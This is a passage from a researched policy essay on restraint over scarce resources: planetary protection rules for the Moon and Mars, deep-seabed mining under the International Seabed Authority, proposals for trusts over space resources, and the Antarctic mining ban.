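That power failed in a minor case in 2019. Beresheet, a lander built by the Israeli non-profit SpaceIL and a state-owned aerospace company, crashed on the Moon that April. It carried a miniature library from the Arch Mission Foundation, an American group that wants to preserve human knowledge off Earth. In August the public learned that the library also contained several thousand dried tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive for years without water. Nova Spivack, the foundation's founder, said he hadn't told SpaceIL about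 them.

The tardigrades can't grow or breed on the Moon, and COSPAR's rules set no limit on organisms there. The failure was in disclosure. The rocket took off from Florida with an American licence, but the officials who reviewed the payload didn't know it contained animals. Licensing officials can stop only what they know about, and missing an interstellar probe hidden inside a telescope would be much worse than missing dried tardigrades.

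NASA responded to the growth of private missions mostly by loosening its rules. In July 2020 it relaxed the requirements for landing on most of the Moon and announced that it would write new guidelines for taking people to Mars. COSPAR made a similar change for the Moon in May 2021. According to SpaceDaily's *The role of the COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection* (2021), most landers would now have to list only the organic substances their engines might release. Missions to the poles and to permanently dark craters, where the ice is, still need a fuller inventory.

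COSPAR rewrote the policy in 2024. The new text explicitly put private missions under Article VI and stated that the policy is voluntary (COSPAR, 2024). The technical limits did not change. The revision made governments' responsibility clearer but gave nobody new power over a company whose government did not care about the policy.

### Mars rules in late 2026

The limits for Mars are also changing. In September 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, ordered an immediate return to the old limit of 1 in 10,000 per mission while the agency reviews its whole system. Missions that search for life keep their existing requirements. Isaacman asked for recommendations by December (the text is in Cowing's *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman*, 2026). NASA's stated objective in the directive is to "further reduce this threshold", which is confusing. Taken literally, a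 lower permitted probability is a stricter rule, but the rest of the directive is about exploring faster with fewer procedures.

On 29 September COSPAR's panel endorsed a similar option. Mission teams could either meet the spore limits or use a model to show that their chance of contaminating Mars over 50 years is at most 1 in 10,000. COSPAR's bureau still had to approve the option, according to Cowing's *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update* (2026). NASA and COSPAR are still making similar changes, but NASA can leave the standard at any time, and Isaacman told staff to work with COSPAR "without presuming commitments or timelines".

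The outcome now depends on the models' inputs. NASA recruited outside experts to reassess the chances that microbes will escape from a spacecraft, survive and grow on Mars. Cowing's *NASA Establishes Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE) Tiger Team* (2026) gives their schedule as September to November. Better data could justify a much less demanding standard, as the wide gap between the two estimates used for Viking shows. But NASA, which wants to fly the missions, also chooses the experts and approves their findings.

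The per-mission limit also lacks the shared total of 1966. Ten missions at the limit would use up the whole of the old 1-in-1,000 allowance. A thousand would bring the chance of contamination to about 9.5%:

1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.095

SpaceX's long-term plan for a city on Mars would need at least a thousand landings. The company had hoped to send uncrewed Starships there in late 2026, but in February its founder, Elon Musk, said that it would put the Moon first and begin on a Mars city in about five to seven years. The American government also puts the Moon first. An executive order of December 2025 calls for astronauts on the Moon by 2028 and the first parts of an outpost there by 2030, with Mars to follow (Benardini, Lalime and colleagues, 2026, *NASA Office of Planetary Protection Update and Status*).

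Astronauts can't come close to meeting the present limits. A human body contains roughly 40 trillion bacteria, about 80 million times the number of spores allowed on a lander. Most of these bacteria aren't spores and would die quickly outside, but spacesuits and habitats leak. COSPAR accepts in its policy that a crew can't contain everything, but says that the goals must not be relaxed for their sake. One way to reconcile the two is to confine people to certain "human exploration zones", which a National Academies committee (2025) planned to study. The rest of Mars would then stay clean for longer, unless the wind carried microbes out of the zones.

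According to Benardini and colleagues, NASA had cancelled its 2020 directive on crewed Mars missions by January 2026. Nobody has yet replaced it with limits that a crew could meet.

### Whether the rules are costly and outdated

Isaacman's case against the old rules is partly historical. The limit of 1 in 10,000 was based on what sterilizing ovens could achieve in the 1960s, not on any finding about Mars. COSPAR expected astronauts to follow soon after the first robots and determine whether Mars had life, so strict controls would be needed only temporarily. No astronauts have gone to Mars, but the controls remain and have in some ways expanded.

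He is right about the origin of the number, and his account matches Meltzer's, so it is odd that he has gone back to it. He also has a point about time. COSPAR counts the 50 years for Mars from each launch, so a lander that leaves in 2028 must not contaminate the planet before 2078, and the next lander will move that date later. The period never ends as long as missions continue, which makes it a small example of the never-ending pause that Hanson feared.

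Some critics argue that contamination has already happened. Meteorite impacts have thrown a lot of rock between Earth and Mars, perhaps with living microbes inside. If so, any species that could thrive on Mars may have got there long ago. Geneticists could also probably recognise a microbe that had recently arrived by spacecraft from its DNA.

Supporters of the rules reply that a microbe travelling to Mars in a rock would usually have to survive a violent launch and a very long trip, whereas a spacecraft can carry it there in months among warm electronics. Nobody knows whether any microbe has made the journey naturally. DNA would help scientists identify a familiar species, but it would be less useful for one they had never catalogued, and it wouldn't repair any damage the microbe had done to a Martian ecosystem. Any such loss would be permanent, while a delay in relaxing the rules can be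 made up later.

Sinibaldi's figures are good evidence that planetary protection is affordable for robotic missions. He concludes that it costs less than a single scientific instrument. However, he works for ESA's safety office, and its contracts prevented him from publishing absolute amounts, so others can't easily check his percentages. The figures also come from agencies that build a few expensive spacecraft. A company landing many cheap ones would have to swab each one, and ESA's teams have done more than 12,000 tests for *Rosalind Franklin* and its carrier alone.

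The critics therefore have a stronger case against the rules' methods than against their purpose. A sensible update would use better data and drop tests that are no longer very informative, but keep the aim of finding out whether Mars has life before we bring life there from Earth.

### How little the agencies gave up

Planetary protection has occasionally led government space agencies to hold back for the benefit of later research. NASA steered the Galileo probe into Jupiter in 2003 and Cassini into Saturn in 2017 so that neither would one day crash into a moon that might harbour life. No court or rival forced NASA to do this, and the research it was protecting may not happen for generations. However, NASA gave up little, because both spacecraft had nearly run out of fuel.

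Agencies can usually follow planetary protection rules by spending a little more on a mission, without giving it up. If protection adds 5% to the cost of a $1 billion Mars lander, the agency pays about $50 million more and still gets its landing. Interim restraint would require much larger sacrifices. A company that had to leave lunar ice alone would lose all its profit from mining it, and a country that could build a Dyson swarm would lose far more. Violators would also stand to gain, for example by seizing an asteroid, whereas a biologist who is careless about contamination ruins their own experiment.

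Since 2020, NASA has loosened the rules, starting with the Moon just as it was planning a base there. This suggests that the rules weaken as the gains from ignoring them increase, but the evidence is only moderate because there were also good scientific reasons to worry less about a place where nothing from Earth can grow.

COSPAR's rules also cover what a spacecraft brings with it but barely restrict what it removes. A company could use all the ice in a polar crater for rocket fuel, destroying billions of years of evidence about how water reached the Moon. Under COSPAR's specific guidelines for such a mission, the company would mainly be expected to file paperwork and list the organic materials on board.

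## The deep seabed and proposals for holding space resources in trust

Unlike COSPAR's rules, which mostly leave extraction alone, the rules for the deep seabed exist to control it. They apply to the roughly half of the ocean floor that lies beyond any country's jurisdiction, which the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls the Area. The International Seabed Authority controls the Area's minerals on humanity's behalf. This is the fullest working example of trusteeship, in which one body holds a resource for others, including people not yet able to claim it.

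Companies most want to mine nodules, potato-sized lumps containing manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt that lie loose on seabed plains four to six kilometres down. Nodules grow by only a few millimetres in a million years, so a mined nodule is permanently lost, as is lunar ice burned as fuel. Nobody has mined them commercially yet.

### Pardo's speech and the moratorium of 1969

On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, warned a General Assembly committee that technology would soon let a few countries appropriate the ocean floor. He asked governments to declare it the common heritage of mankind and to set up an agency to manage it. Pardo thought an agency founded in 1970 could earn $6 billion a year by 1975, leaving at least $5 billion of that for poor countries.

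His estimate depended on national waters staying narrow. During the next 15 years of negotiations, coastal countries claimed more of the sea, and the finished convention gave them the resources out to 200 nautical miles and sometimes further. That area included most of the offshore oil, so the trust received only the resources beyond it.

The closest precedent for interim restraint is probably a resolution the General Assembly adopted in December 1969. It declared that, until an international regime existed, countries and companies were "bound to refrain" from exploiting the deep seabed and nobody would recognise any claim to it. The vote was 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions. The United States, the Soviet Union and most other countries with any prospect of mining there voted against it, and they pointed out that such resolutions are only recommendations.

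A year later the Assembly declared the seabed the common heritage of mankind by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. This time the United States voted in favour. The declaration contained no explicit moratorium, so governments that had rejected one could accept the principle.

In 1974 an American company, Deepsea Ventures, made the first private claim, to exclusive rights over about 60,000 square kilometres of the Pacific floor, and asked the State Department to protect it. The department refused. In 1978 a consortium raised about 800 tonnes of nodules in a test, but metal prices then stayed too low to justify a mine. The moratorium may have discouraged a few investors, but there was no profitable mine for it to stop.

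### Site banking

Part XI of the 1982 convention gives all rights in the Area's seabed resources to "mankind as a whole". Nobody can sell the minerals until a contractor recovers them and gains title. The convention thus settles who owns seabed minerals before and after recovery, a question the Outer Space Treaty left open for the Moon.

According to IISD's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), the Authority's mandate is to "organize, regulate, and control" all mineral activities in the Area. A 36-member Council makes most of the decisions, with advice from an expert Legal and Technical Commission. Part XI also provided for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would own.

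To give the Enterprise and poorer countries somewhere to mine, the negotiators devised site banking. For nodules it works like this:

1. A company finds a member government to sponsor it and explores an area large enough for two mines.
2. It divides the area into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and gives the Authority all its data on both.
3. The Authority has 45 days to choose one part, which it reserves for the Enterprise and developing countries.
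4. The company gets a contract for the other part.
5. The reserved part stays in the bank until the Enterprise, a developing country or a company that such a country sponsors applies to explore it.

Parents use the same method when one child cuts the cake and the other chooses. If the two parts are worth $10 billion together and the company divides them into parts worth $6 billion and $4 billion, the Authority can take the larger one, so the company does best by dividing evenly. The beneficiaries also get a surveyed site without paying for the survey, which is a large benefit to a country with no research ships.

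The method depends on the company reporting its data honestly. A company that knew one part was worth $7 billion and the other $3 billion could report figures that made the poorer part look slightly better, and the Authority would then choose it. The convention lets the Authority ask an independent expert whether the company has submitted all the required data, but the expert can't easily check nodules that only the company has sampled.

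Later rules on sulphide and cobalt-rich crust deposits weakened site banking by letting companies offer the Enterprise a stake in a future joint venture instead of a reserved site. The stake is worth something only if the company eventually mines, whereas a reserved site keeps its minerals either way.

### Rival licences and the agreement of 1994

In 1980, without waiting for the convention, the United States Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which let the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to mine the international seabed. Congress described this as an interim programme, to last until a suitable treaty came into force for the United States. Six other industrial countries, including the Soviet Union, passed laws of their own by 1985, and eight Western governments agreed not to license overlapping sites.

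President Reagan refused to sign the convention. He objected to its limits on production, its requirement that companies sell their technology to the Enterprise, and its review procedure, which would have let other countries impose amendments on the United States.

Nobody mined under the national licences, but the rival system could have left the Authority without most of the countries that could pay for it or use it. In 1994, shortly before the convention came into force, governments rewrote much of Part XI. They removed the forced sale of technology, the production limits and the special review procedure. They also withdrew the Enterprise's promised funding and required it to begin with joint ventures. Four of the Council's seats go to countries that have invested heavily in seabed mining, and any three of them can now block most important decisions.

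Because of the changes, almost every industrial country joined, including Germany, Japan, Britain and France. The convention now has about 170 parties. President Clinton signed the new agreement, but the Senate has never voted on it.

Site banking remained, but with a time limit. If the Enterprise leaves a reserved site unused for 15 years, the company that contributed it can apply to mine it, provided it offers the Enterprise a share in the venture. The 15 years don't begin until the Enterprise starts operating independently, which it has not yet done.

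### How one company came to hold the reserved sites

Nauru, a Pacific island country of about 12,000 people, sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), which has explored about 75,000 square kilometres of reserved seabed between Hawaii and Mexico. Tonga sponsors Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML), whose sites are also reserved. Both companies belong to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm.

This arrangement is legal, and neither country could have paid for exploration alone. But the negotiators reserved these sites to give developing countries a real share in seabed mining, and that share now depends on what two very small governments can negotiate with a company that could look for another sponsor. Tonga and Papua New Guinea made similar use of their orbital positions. A reservation can keep other companies from taking a site without giving its owner much bargaining power.

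In June 2021 Nauru invoked a clause of the 1994 agreement known as the two-year rule. When a member says one of its companies intends to apply to mine, the Council has two years to finish the mining regulations. If it misses that deadline, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" any application it receives. Lawyers disagree about whether that obliges the Council to approve an application. The deadline passed in July 2023 without regulations. The Council declared that nobody should mine until it had adopted them, and NORI held off applying.

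The two-year rule makes sense as protection against an endless pause, which was Hanson's worry. It also gave a company and one small country the power to trigger a deadline for everyone else.

The Council's voting rules make regulations hard to adopt and mining plans hard to reject. The Council can adopt regulations only by consensus, so one member can hold them up. But once the Commission recommends a mining plan, the Council can reject it only with two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority within each of its four voting groups. Some groups have four members, so if two members of such a group support the plan, the other 34 countries on the Council can't stop it. The Commission might never recommend a plan without regulations in place, but the default still favours release in a body that was supposed to release resources cautiously.

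So far the difficulty of agreeing on regulations has mattered more. In July 2025 the Council finished reading through 107 draft regulations but was still far from agreement (Bottollier-Depois, *New deep sea mining rules lack consensus despite US pressure*, 2025). It put off the rules again in July 2026 (Mongabay, *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract*, 2026).

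Many governments welcome the delay. Palau, Fiji and Samoa launched an alliance for a moratorium in 2022. *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) reports that more than 40 governments now oppose mining until scientists know more about the damage it would do. This figure comes from a campaign group, the Center for Biological Diversity, and covers positions of varying strictness. Other members want mining to start and are worried about the delays, according to IISD's *Complexity and controversy dominate talks on deep seabed exploitation rules* (2026). The Authority has issued 31 contracts for exploration and none for mining, so mining is paused in practice, although the members have never agreed to a pause.

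### The American licences of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up seabed mining under the 1980 act, including in international waters. The Metals Company's American subsidiary soon applied to NOAA for many of the areas that NORI and TOML were exploring under the Authority's contracts. The United States is not a party to the convention, and the Authority had reserved those areas for developing countries.

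The Council responded in July 2025 by asking its Commission to investigate whether contractors were breaking their obligations. NORI and TOML took the Authority to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in June 2026, arguing that the investigation was unfair. These were the first contentious cases to reach the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026).

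The chamber issued interim orders on 18 July without deciding who was right. It told the Authority to follow due process and both sides not to make the dispute worse. The Metals Company's chief executive, Gerard Barron, said in Ocean News' *Tribunal Rules ISA Must Honor TMC Contractor Rights in Seabed Dispute* that the chamber had confirmed contractors' legal rights. Greenpeace (2026) replied that the chamber had not found any violation of those rights. Both statements are accurate. The investigation continues, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* (2026).

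Two days before NORI's exploration contract was due to expire on 22 July, the Council extended it for five years, even though NORI's parent company was trying to bypass the Authority. Oceanographic Magazine's *Deep sea mining* reports that governments called the extension "not a sign of approval" of the company's conduct. They had limited room to refuse, because the 1994 agreement entitles a contractor to an extension if it has tried in good faith to do the work but couldn't finish preparing to mine for reasons outside its control.

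NOAA has meanwhile certified an exploration application from The Metals Company's subsidiary, which means it accepted that the application could proceed. Conservation groups sued on 30 September, saying that NOAA had withheld documents the public was entitled to see, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The Metals Company expects a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Schuler (2026), in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, reports that a competitor, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., cleared an early stage of the process in June.

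In November, the United States also awarded its first deep-sea exploration leases in its own waters, where it doesn't need the Authority's permission. Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, reports that a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre. Rights to a resource can be very cheap before anyone has exploited it.

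### Who would hold space resources, and for whom

Several people and organisations have proposed trusts for space. The designs differ in who would hold title, who would decide when others may use the resources, who would benefit, and who could change the terms.

| Design | Holds title | Decides on release | Benefits | Can amend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed regime | Mankind, with the Authority acting for it | The Council, on its Commission's advice | Contractors, their sponsors and, through future royalties, everyone | Council by consensus, then the Assembly and three-quarters of the parties |
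| Lunar resources trust | Trustees, for whatever others transfer to them | Trustees, within the trust's terms | Whoever the terms name | Whoever the terms empower |
| Dividend fund | A public body | Governments that issue licences | Everyone alive | Governments that set it up |
| Revived Trusteeship Council | Nobody, with the Council supervising | UN members | Present and future generations | Two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council |
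| Staged release | Nobody, until each stage opens | A timetable | Whoever qualifies at each stage | Not settled |

The lunar resources trust, proposed by the Open Lunar Foundation, is the easiest to start because it needs no treaty, only someone with property to give and trustees willing to manage it. Nobody owns the Moon, so it can't be placed in the trust, but a company could transfer ice it had extracted, survey data or part of its income. A voluntary trust will probably stay small, because contributors would give up money that their competitors kept. Its main value would be to test rules that governments could later adopt on a larger scale.

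A dividend fund would charge for the use of space resources and pay everyone a share of the revenue. The usual model is Alaska, which saves at least a quarter of its mineral royalties and has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. The state constitution protects the savings but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

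In space the payments would be tiny for a long time. If a lunar mine sold $8 billion of ice and paid a 10% royalty, each person's share would be

$800 million ÷ 8 billion people = 10 cents

A dividend also gives living people a reason to open up resources faster, since they get the money and people born later get whatever is left. Alaska limits this by saving part of its royalties. A space fund meant to support interim restraint would have to save most of its income, or pay out only from investment returns.

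The UN Charter already provides for a Trusteeship Council, which supervised the countries that governed 11 territories until the inhabitants could govern themselves. It suspended its work in 1994 after Palau, the last of these territories, became independent. In 1997 Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, suggested that governments use the Council to look after the environment and shared areas, including outer space. Governments agreed in 2005 to abolish it but never amended the Charter to do so. In 2021 António Guterres, a later secretary-general, proposed that it could represent future generations.

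The Trusteeship Council's old job could end because the people of Palau could eventually vote on their own future. A trust for people born in ten thousand years would have no similar endpoint, since they can't tell the trustee that they are ready. Giving the Council real powers over space would also require an amendment to the UN Charter, which any permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

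#### Opening space in stages

The idea of a staged release comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes how the United States and China might delay superintelligence until 2040 and then use it well. A supplement on space governance raises the possibility of distributing 10% of space resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains that the group moved the space material out of the main text because it feared that policymakers in Washington would find auctions of galaxies too strange.

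If the wait for each share were ten times as long as for the one before, the fifth would open after 100,000 years and the tenth after ten billion. Ord estimates that humanity loses one part in five billion of what it could reach each year, so a wait of 100,000 years would lose about one part in 50,000. A wait of a billion years would lose roughly a fifth, so the last shares would have to open sooner or consist of nearby galaxies.

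Distributing space in stages would let people learn from one round before holding the next. If the first distribution turned out to be unfair or foolish, 90% would remain. A group that nobody represents today, or that doesn't exist yet, could still receive something. But 10% is a lot to distribute on a first attempt. Releasing space by distance would be more cautious. People could first assign the stars within 1,000 light years of the Sun, which number very roughly ten million, less than 0.01% of the Milky Way's stars, and leave everything further out for later.

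Whoever received the first share would have a century to grow before the next round, and might then be strong enough to take the rest or change the timetable. The supplement therefore suggests that every probe might have to carry a "nightwatchman" AI to stop settlers from seizing others' resources. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* argues that enforcement has to travel with the settlers because stars are too far apart for anyone to punish a violation afterwards. A timetable alone would therefore be the weakest of these trusts, since nobody would be guarding the unreleased resources.

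### Whether people should be able to sell their shares

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed in 1986 that everyone alive on a chosen day should get an equal share of all unclaimed resources in space, as "genuine, permanent, transferable ownership". Because people could sell their shares, this equal division might not last. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann develop the proposal, called Inheritance Day, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. They expect AI to make human skills nearly worthless, so people will need capital to live on, and giving out unclaimed resources could provide it without taking anything from existing owners.

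They also argue that letting people claim whatever they reach first is wasteful. Suppose an asteroid is worth $10 billion and five companies have equal chances of getting there first. Each would spend up to $2 billion on the race, so together they could spend as much as the asteroid is worth before mining anything. If ownership were already settled, they would have no need to race.

Peterson and colleagues would let people trade part of their share immediately. Trustees would hold the rest and release it gradually, much as parents do for a young heir, because nobody has experience managing star systems. This reason for delay differs from the one behind interim restraint. Humanity would permanently settle who owns what on Inheritance Day, and only the handover would be gradual.

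Supporters of free sale argue that trade moves resources to people who can make better use of them. Peterson and colleagues cite the economist Ronald Coase's theorem. Roughly, if ownership is clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will trade until no further deal could benefit both sides, however the resources were first divided. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that the standard arguments for markets largely survive advanced AI and space settlement, and it criticises the long reflection as likely to turn illiberal in practice. On this view, forbidding a poor person to sell a distant galaxy does not help them if they need the money today.

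Coase's theorem says nothing about who ends up rich, however. The world's households own something like $500 trillion. If buyers valued all of space at 1% of that, each person's share would sell for about $600:

$5 trillion ÷ 8 billion ≈ $625

Someone with a billion dollars could buy the shares of 1.6 million people. Many sellers would need the money urgently and have little idea of what they were giving up. The imaginary treaty of 1700 had the same problem. The price would rise if enough people refused to sell, but buyers could gain most of the power without buying everyone's share.

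Something similar happened in Russia, where the government began giving nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies in 1992. Many people sold theirs for very little, and within a few years a small group controlled much of the country's industry, helped by later insider deals. Peterson and colleagues point instead to Poland, where 27 million people received vouchers in competing investment funds that held shares in the privatised companies. That spread the risk and put someone in charge of improving each company, though it would not by itself stop people from selling.

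The scenario in *AI 2040* lets people sell, and some buy up other people's galaxies. Those who sold are rich by today's standards but permanently far behind. The supplement floats a waiting period before anyone can sell. A stricter rule would ban sales altogether, along with loans secured on a share and leases so long that they amount to sales. Many countries already forbid people to sell their organs or sign away their state pensions. The cost of such a ban is that it would block good trades as well as bad ones, and that enforcing it would mean policing private contracts for as long as the shares lasted. (The post *On Owning Galaxies* doubts that property rights would survive superintelligence in the first place.)

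Part XI suggests a compromise. It forbids the sale of minerals in the ground but allows the sale of minerals a contractor has recovered. Someone with a share of space could likewise sell a year's energy from a star, or lease the star for 20 years, while still owning it, so a bad bargain would be temporary. This protection has limits. Nauru and Tonga never sold their reserved sites, yet a foreign company controls the work there. Short leases with published terms would protect the owners better than a ban on sale alone.

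### What a trustee can do about outsiders

All of these designs face the objection that a trustee with no power over non-members has no real control over the resources it holds. If the United States can license a mine on a site that the Authority has reserved for others, the reservation looks worthless. The Authority has no ships to enforce it, and an American court will apply American law.

Investors seem to take the American route seriously. The Metals Company's shares were up 13% on the morning it announced that a decision was near. Two months after Trump's order, Korea Zinc agreed to invest $85 million in the company, even though its home country, South Korea, belongs to the Authority. Members of the convention have promised not to recognise claims to seabed minerals made outside its rules, but that promise has little effect if their own companies can finance those claims.

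The Metals Company's behaviour also provides evidence on the other side. NORI applied to renew its contract with the Authority in January 2026, nine months after the American order, and then defended its position before the tribunal. It probably would not have done so if it thought the Authority had nothing of value to offer. It may have wanted only a cheap fallback in case the American permit failed, but even then the Authority's contract would have some value.

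An American permit also gives only limited protection. It excludes other American companies, and those of any country that agrees to respect it, but it doesn't bind China. In the view of China and most other countries, a Chinese company with a contract from the Authority could lawfully mine a site that NOAA had licensed to someone else. The Metals Company has also relied on businesses in the Authority's member countries. Its mining ship belongs to Allseas, which is headquartered in Switzerland, and the company has planned to process nodules in Japan. If those governments enforced their promise, The Metals Company would need a new ship, a new smelter and customers willing to buy metal mined under a disputed claim.

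The Authority's members have not acted. In July 2026 they unanimously supported its exclusive mandate, as IISD reports, and discussed asking the tribunal for an opinion on activities outside the convention. An opinion might make it easier for them to act but wouldn't force them to.

A trustee can therefore keep outsiders from taking a resource only to the extent that its members refuse to deal with them. Because metal prices were low in the 1980s, the Authority's supporters did not have to decide whether to refuse, and in 1994 they persuaded most of the outsiders to join by giving them much of what they wanted. If NOAA issues the permit, members will have to make that decision for the first time about a company that is ready to mine.

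A lunar trust could use the same leverage against a company selling rocket fuel, as long as most of the company's potential customers were from countries in the trust. Those customers could agree in advance not to buy fuel made from ice taken from a reserved crater. The trust would have much less leverage over a country that mined asteroids to build its own Dyson swarm, because that country would use the material itself instead of selling it.

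## Antarctic mining and Arctic fishing bans agreed before exploitation was feasible

The seabed rules came under serious strain only once a company was ready to mine. Governments banned mining in Antarctica and unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean before anyone could profit from either, and both bans are still in force. These bans are the best evidence for MacAskill's hope that governments will readily give up what they don't expect to have. Starting early isn't enough on its own, though, since the Moon Agreement was also early and the space powers refused to join it.

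### The veil of uncertainty

Early agreement might be easier because countries give up little when there is no profit yet, and because they don't know who would win a race for the resource.

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan built a theory on the second reason, which they call the veil of uncertainty. People usually know how a single decision will affect them, so they fight over it. They are much less sure how a general rule will affect them over several decades, so each has a selfish reason to choose a rule they would find acceptable in any position they might end up in. A dairy farmer might fight a cut in milk subsidies but accept a rule against all subsidies.

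The political scientist Oran Young's *The politics of international regime formation* (1989) asks why countries agree on rules for some shared problems but not for others that seem similar. In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), Young distinguishes the veil of uncertainty from the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance. Rawls asks people to imagine that they don't know their place in society. Negotiators behind a veil of uncertainty know whom they represent but can't predict how an arrangement will affect them over time. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2001) adds that if a decision has effects for long enough, people may not even be able to favour their own descendants, because they can't predict what their descendants will be like.

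Suppose two countries contest a prize worth 100, and racing for it costs each of them 20. A country with probability *p* of winning can expect

100*p* − 20

At even odds, each country expects 30 from racing. An equal split without a race would give each 50, so both prefer to share. If the odds move to 75–25, the leader expects 55 from racing and refuses an equal split. The laggard expects only 5, so some unequal splits would still leave both better off than racing.

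| Leader's chance of winning | Leader expects from racing | Laggard expects from racing | Leader's share in deals that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 30 | 30 to 70 |
| 70% | 50 | 10 | 50 to 90 |
| 75% | 55 | 5 | 55 to 95 |
| 80% | 60 | 0 | 60 to 100 |

An equal split stops being attractive to the leader at 70%. Beyond 80%, the laggard would lose by racing, so its threat to race is no longer believable and the leader can take the prize without offering the laggard anything.

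How far ahead a country can be and still accept an equal split depends on what racing costs. If racing cost each side only 5, the leader would refuse an equal split once its chance of winning passed 55%. The solar system is probably worth far more than any race for it would cost, so a country that cared only about its average gain would refuse an equal split almost as soon as it pulled ahead. In Moorhouse's calculation, an equal split stays acceptable to both sides until one has a 92% chance, because his countries mainly want to avoid ending up with almost nothing. Fear of a war would also lead countries to accept equal splits at more uneven odds, since a war would make racing much more expensive.

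The two countries must also roughly agree on their odds of winning, so uncertainty helps only if their governments acknowledge it. If each thinks it has a 75% chance, each will demand at least 55 of a prize worth 100, and no division can satisfy both.

### Antarctica's frozen claims

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentine sailors fired over the heads of a British party that was trying to land. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims, recognised nobody else's, and reserved the right to make their own later.

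These nine countries and three others signed *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959). Article IV deals with the claims by leaving them unresolved:

- No country gives up an existing claim by joining, and no country has to recognise anyone else's.
- Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim.
- No country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty contains the most useful rule for interim restraint. Occupying land normally strengthens a country's claim to it, which gives every country a reason to get there first. Under Article IV, nothing a country does while the treaty is in force, such as building a base in 1965, can support a territorial claim. A similar clause for space could state that no mine or base established during a pause would count towards a later claim. That would reduce the incentive to build them during the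 pause to strengthen later claims.

A space treaty clause that froze territorial claims, like the one in the Antarctic Treaty, wouldn't remove the incentive to strengthen them, because governments may not expect the freeze to last. In 1977 Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its Esperanza base, and in January 1978 her son became the first person known to have been born in Antarctica. The birth couldn't support Argentina's claim under the treaty, but it might have helped if the treaty had collapsed. The clause would also do little about an asteroid that a company had already consumed, or a star system full of one country's machines.

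The treaty made cheating hard to hide. Countries must give notice of their expeditions, and inspectors from any country with a vote may enter any station at any time. The original twelve members have permanent votes, and others can earn a vote by doing substantial scientific research in Antarctica. This let countries gain influence there without taking territory.

### From a voluntary pause to a ban

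The negotiators of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty considered covering minerals but decided it would be premature, according to *Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, from a US State Department handbook. Governments therefore did nothing about mining when the stakes were lowest. They took up the subject in 1970, after prospecting companies had asked about exploring the surrounding ocean.

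In 1977 the voting countries urged their own citizens and other states to "refrain from all exploration and exploitation" of minerals as long as talks were making progress towards an agreed regime. This repeated and strengthened an appeal from 1975. The pause was voluntary and had no end date. Nobody mined, but this is weak evidence of restraint because ice covers about 98% of the continent and no company had found a deposit worth the expense.

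The pause on Antarctic mining still allowed geological research, though the State Department concedes that some of the methods were "virtually indistinguishable" from prospecting. Unlike prospectors, scientists had to give notice of their expeditions and publish what they found. A rule that allowed only scientific probes to leave the solar system would need a similar test, but publishing results wouldn't show what else a probe could do.

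The talks produced a convention in June 1988, after six years. It would have permitted mining under strict conditions:

- A company could prospect, but it needed an approved plan before it explored a deposit in detail or mined it.
- Nobody could begin until governments had enough information to judge that the work would do no significant harm to the environment.
- A company would have to pay for environmental damage even if it wasn't at fault.

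The convention could take effect only if all seven claimant countries joined. On 22 May 1989 Bob Hawke, Australia's prime minister, announced that Australia would not sign and wanted a ban instead. France joined Australia in pursuing a ban that August. Two accidents had strengthened the case for one. An Argentine ship had spilled fuel off the Antarctic Peninsula in January 1989, and the *Exxon Valdez* had spilled far more oil in Alaska in March. Australia's motives were mixed. Its Treasury objected to the convention over revenue and subsidies. New Zealand, which had led the work on the convention, was "appalled", according to The Strategist's *Antarctic environmental anniversary a reminder that diplomacy is key to regional security*.

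The Australian Antarctic Division's *The Madrid Protocol* recounts that governments then negotiated the ban in just under a year. They adopted the Madrid Protocol in October 1991, and it took effect in January 1998, after all 26 countries with voting rights in 1991 had ratified it. Article 7 prohibits "any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research."

In 1988 the governments agreed to permit Antarctic mining, and three years later they agreed to ban it, although they had learned little in between about who would win a race for the minerals. The veil of uncertainty alone therefore can't explain the ban. Public opinion and two prime ministers were responsible for much of the change.

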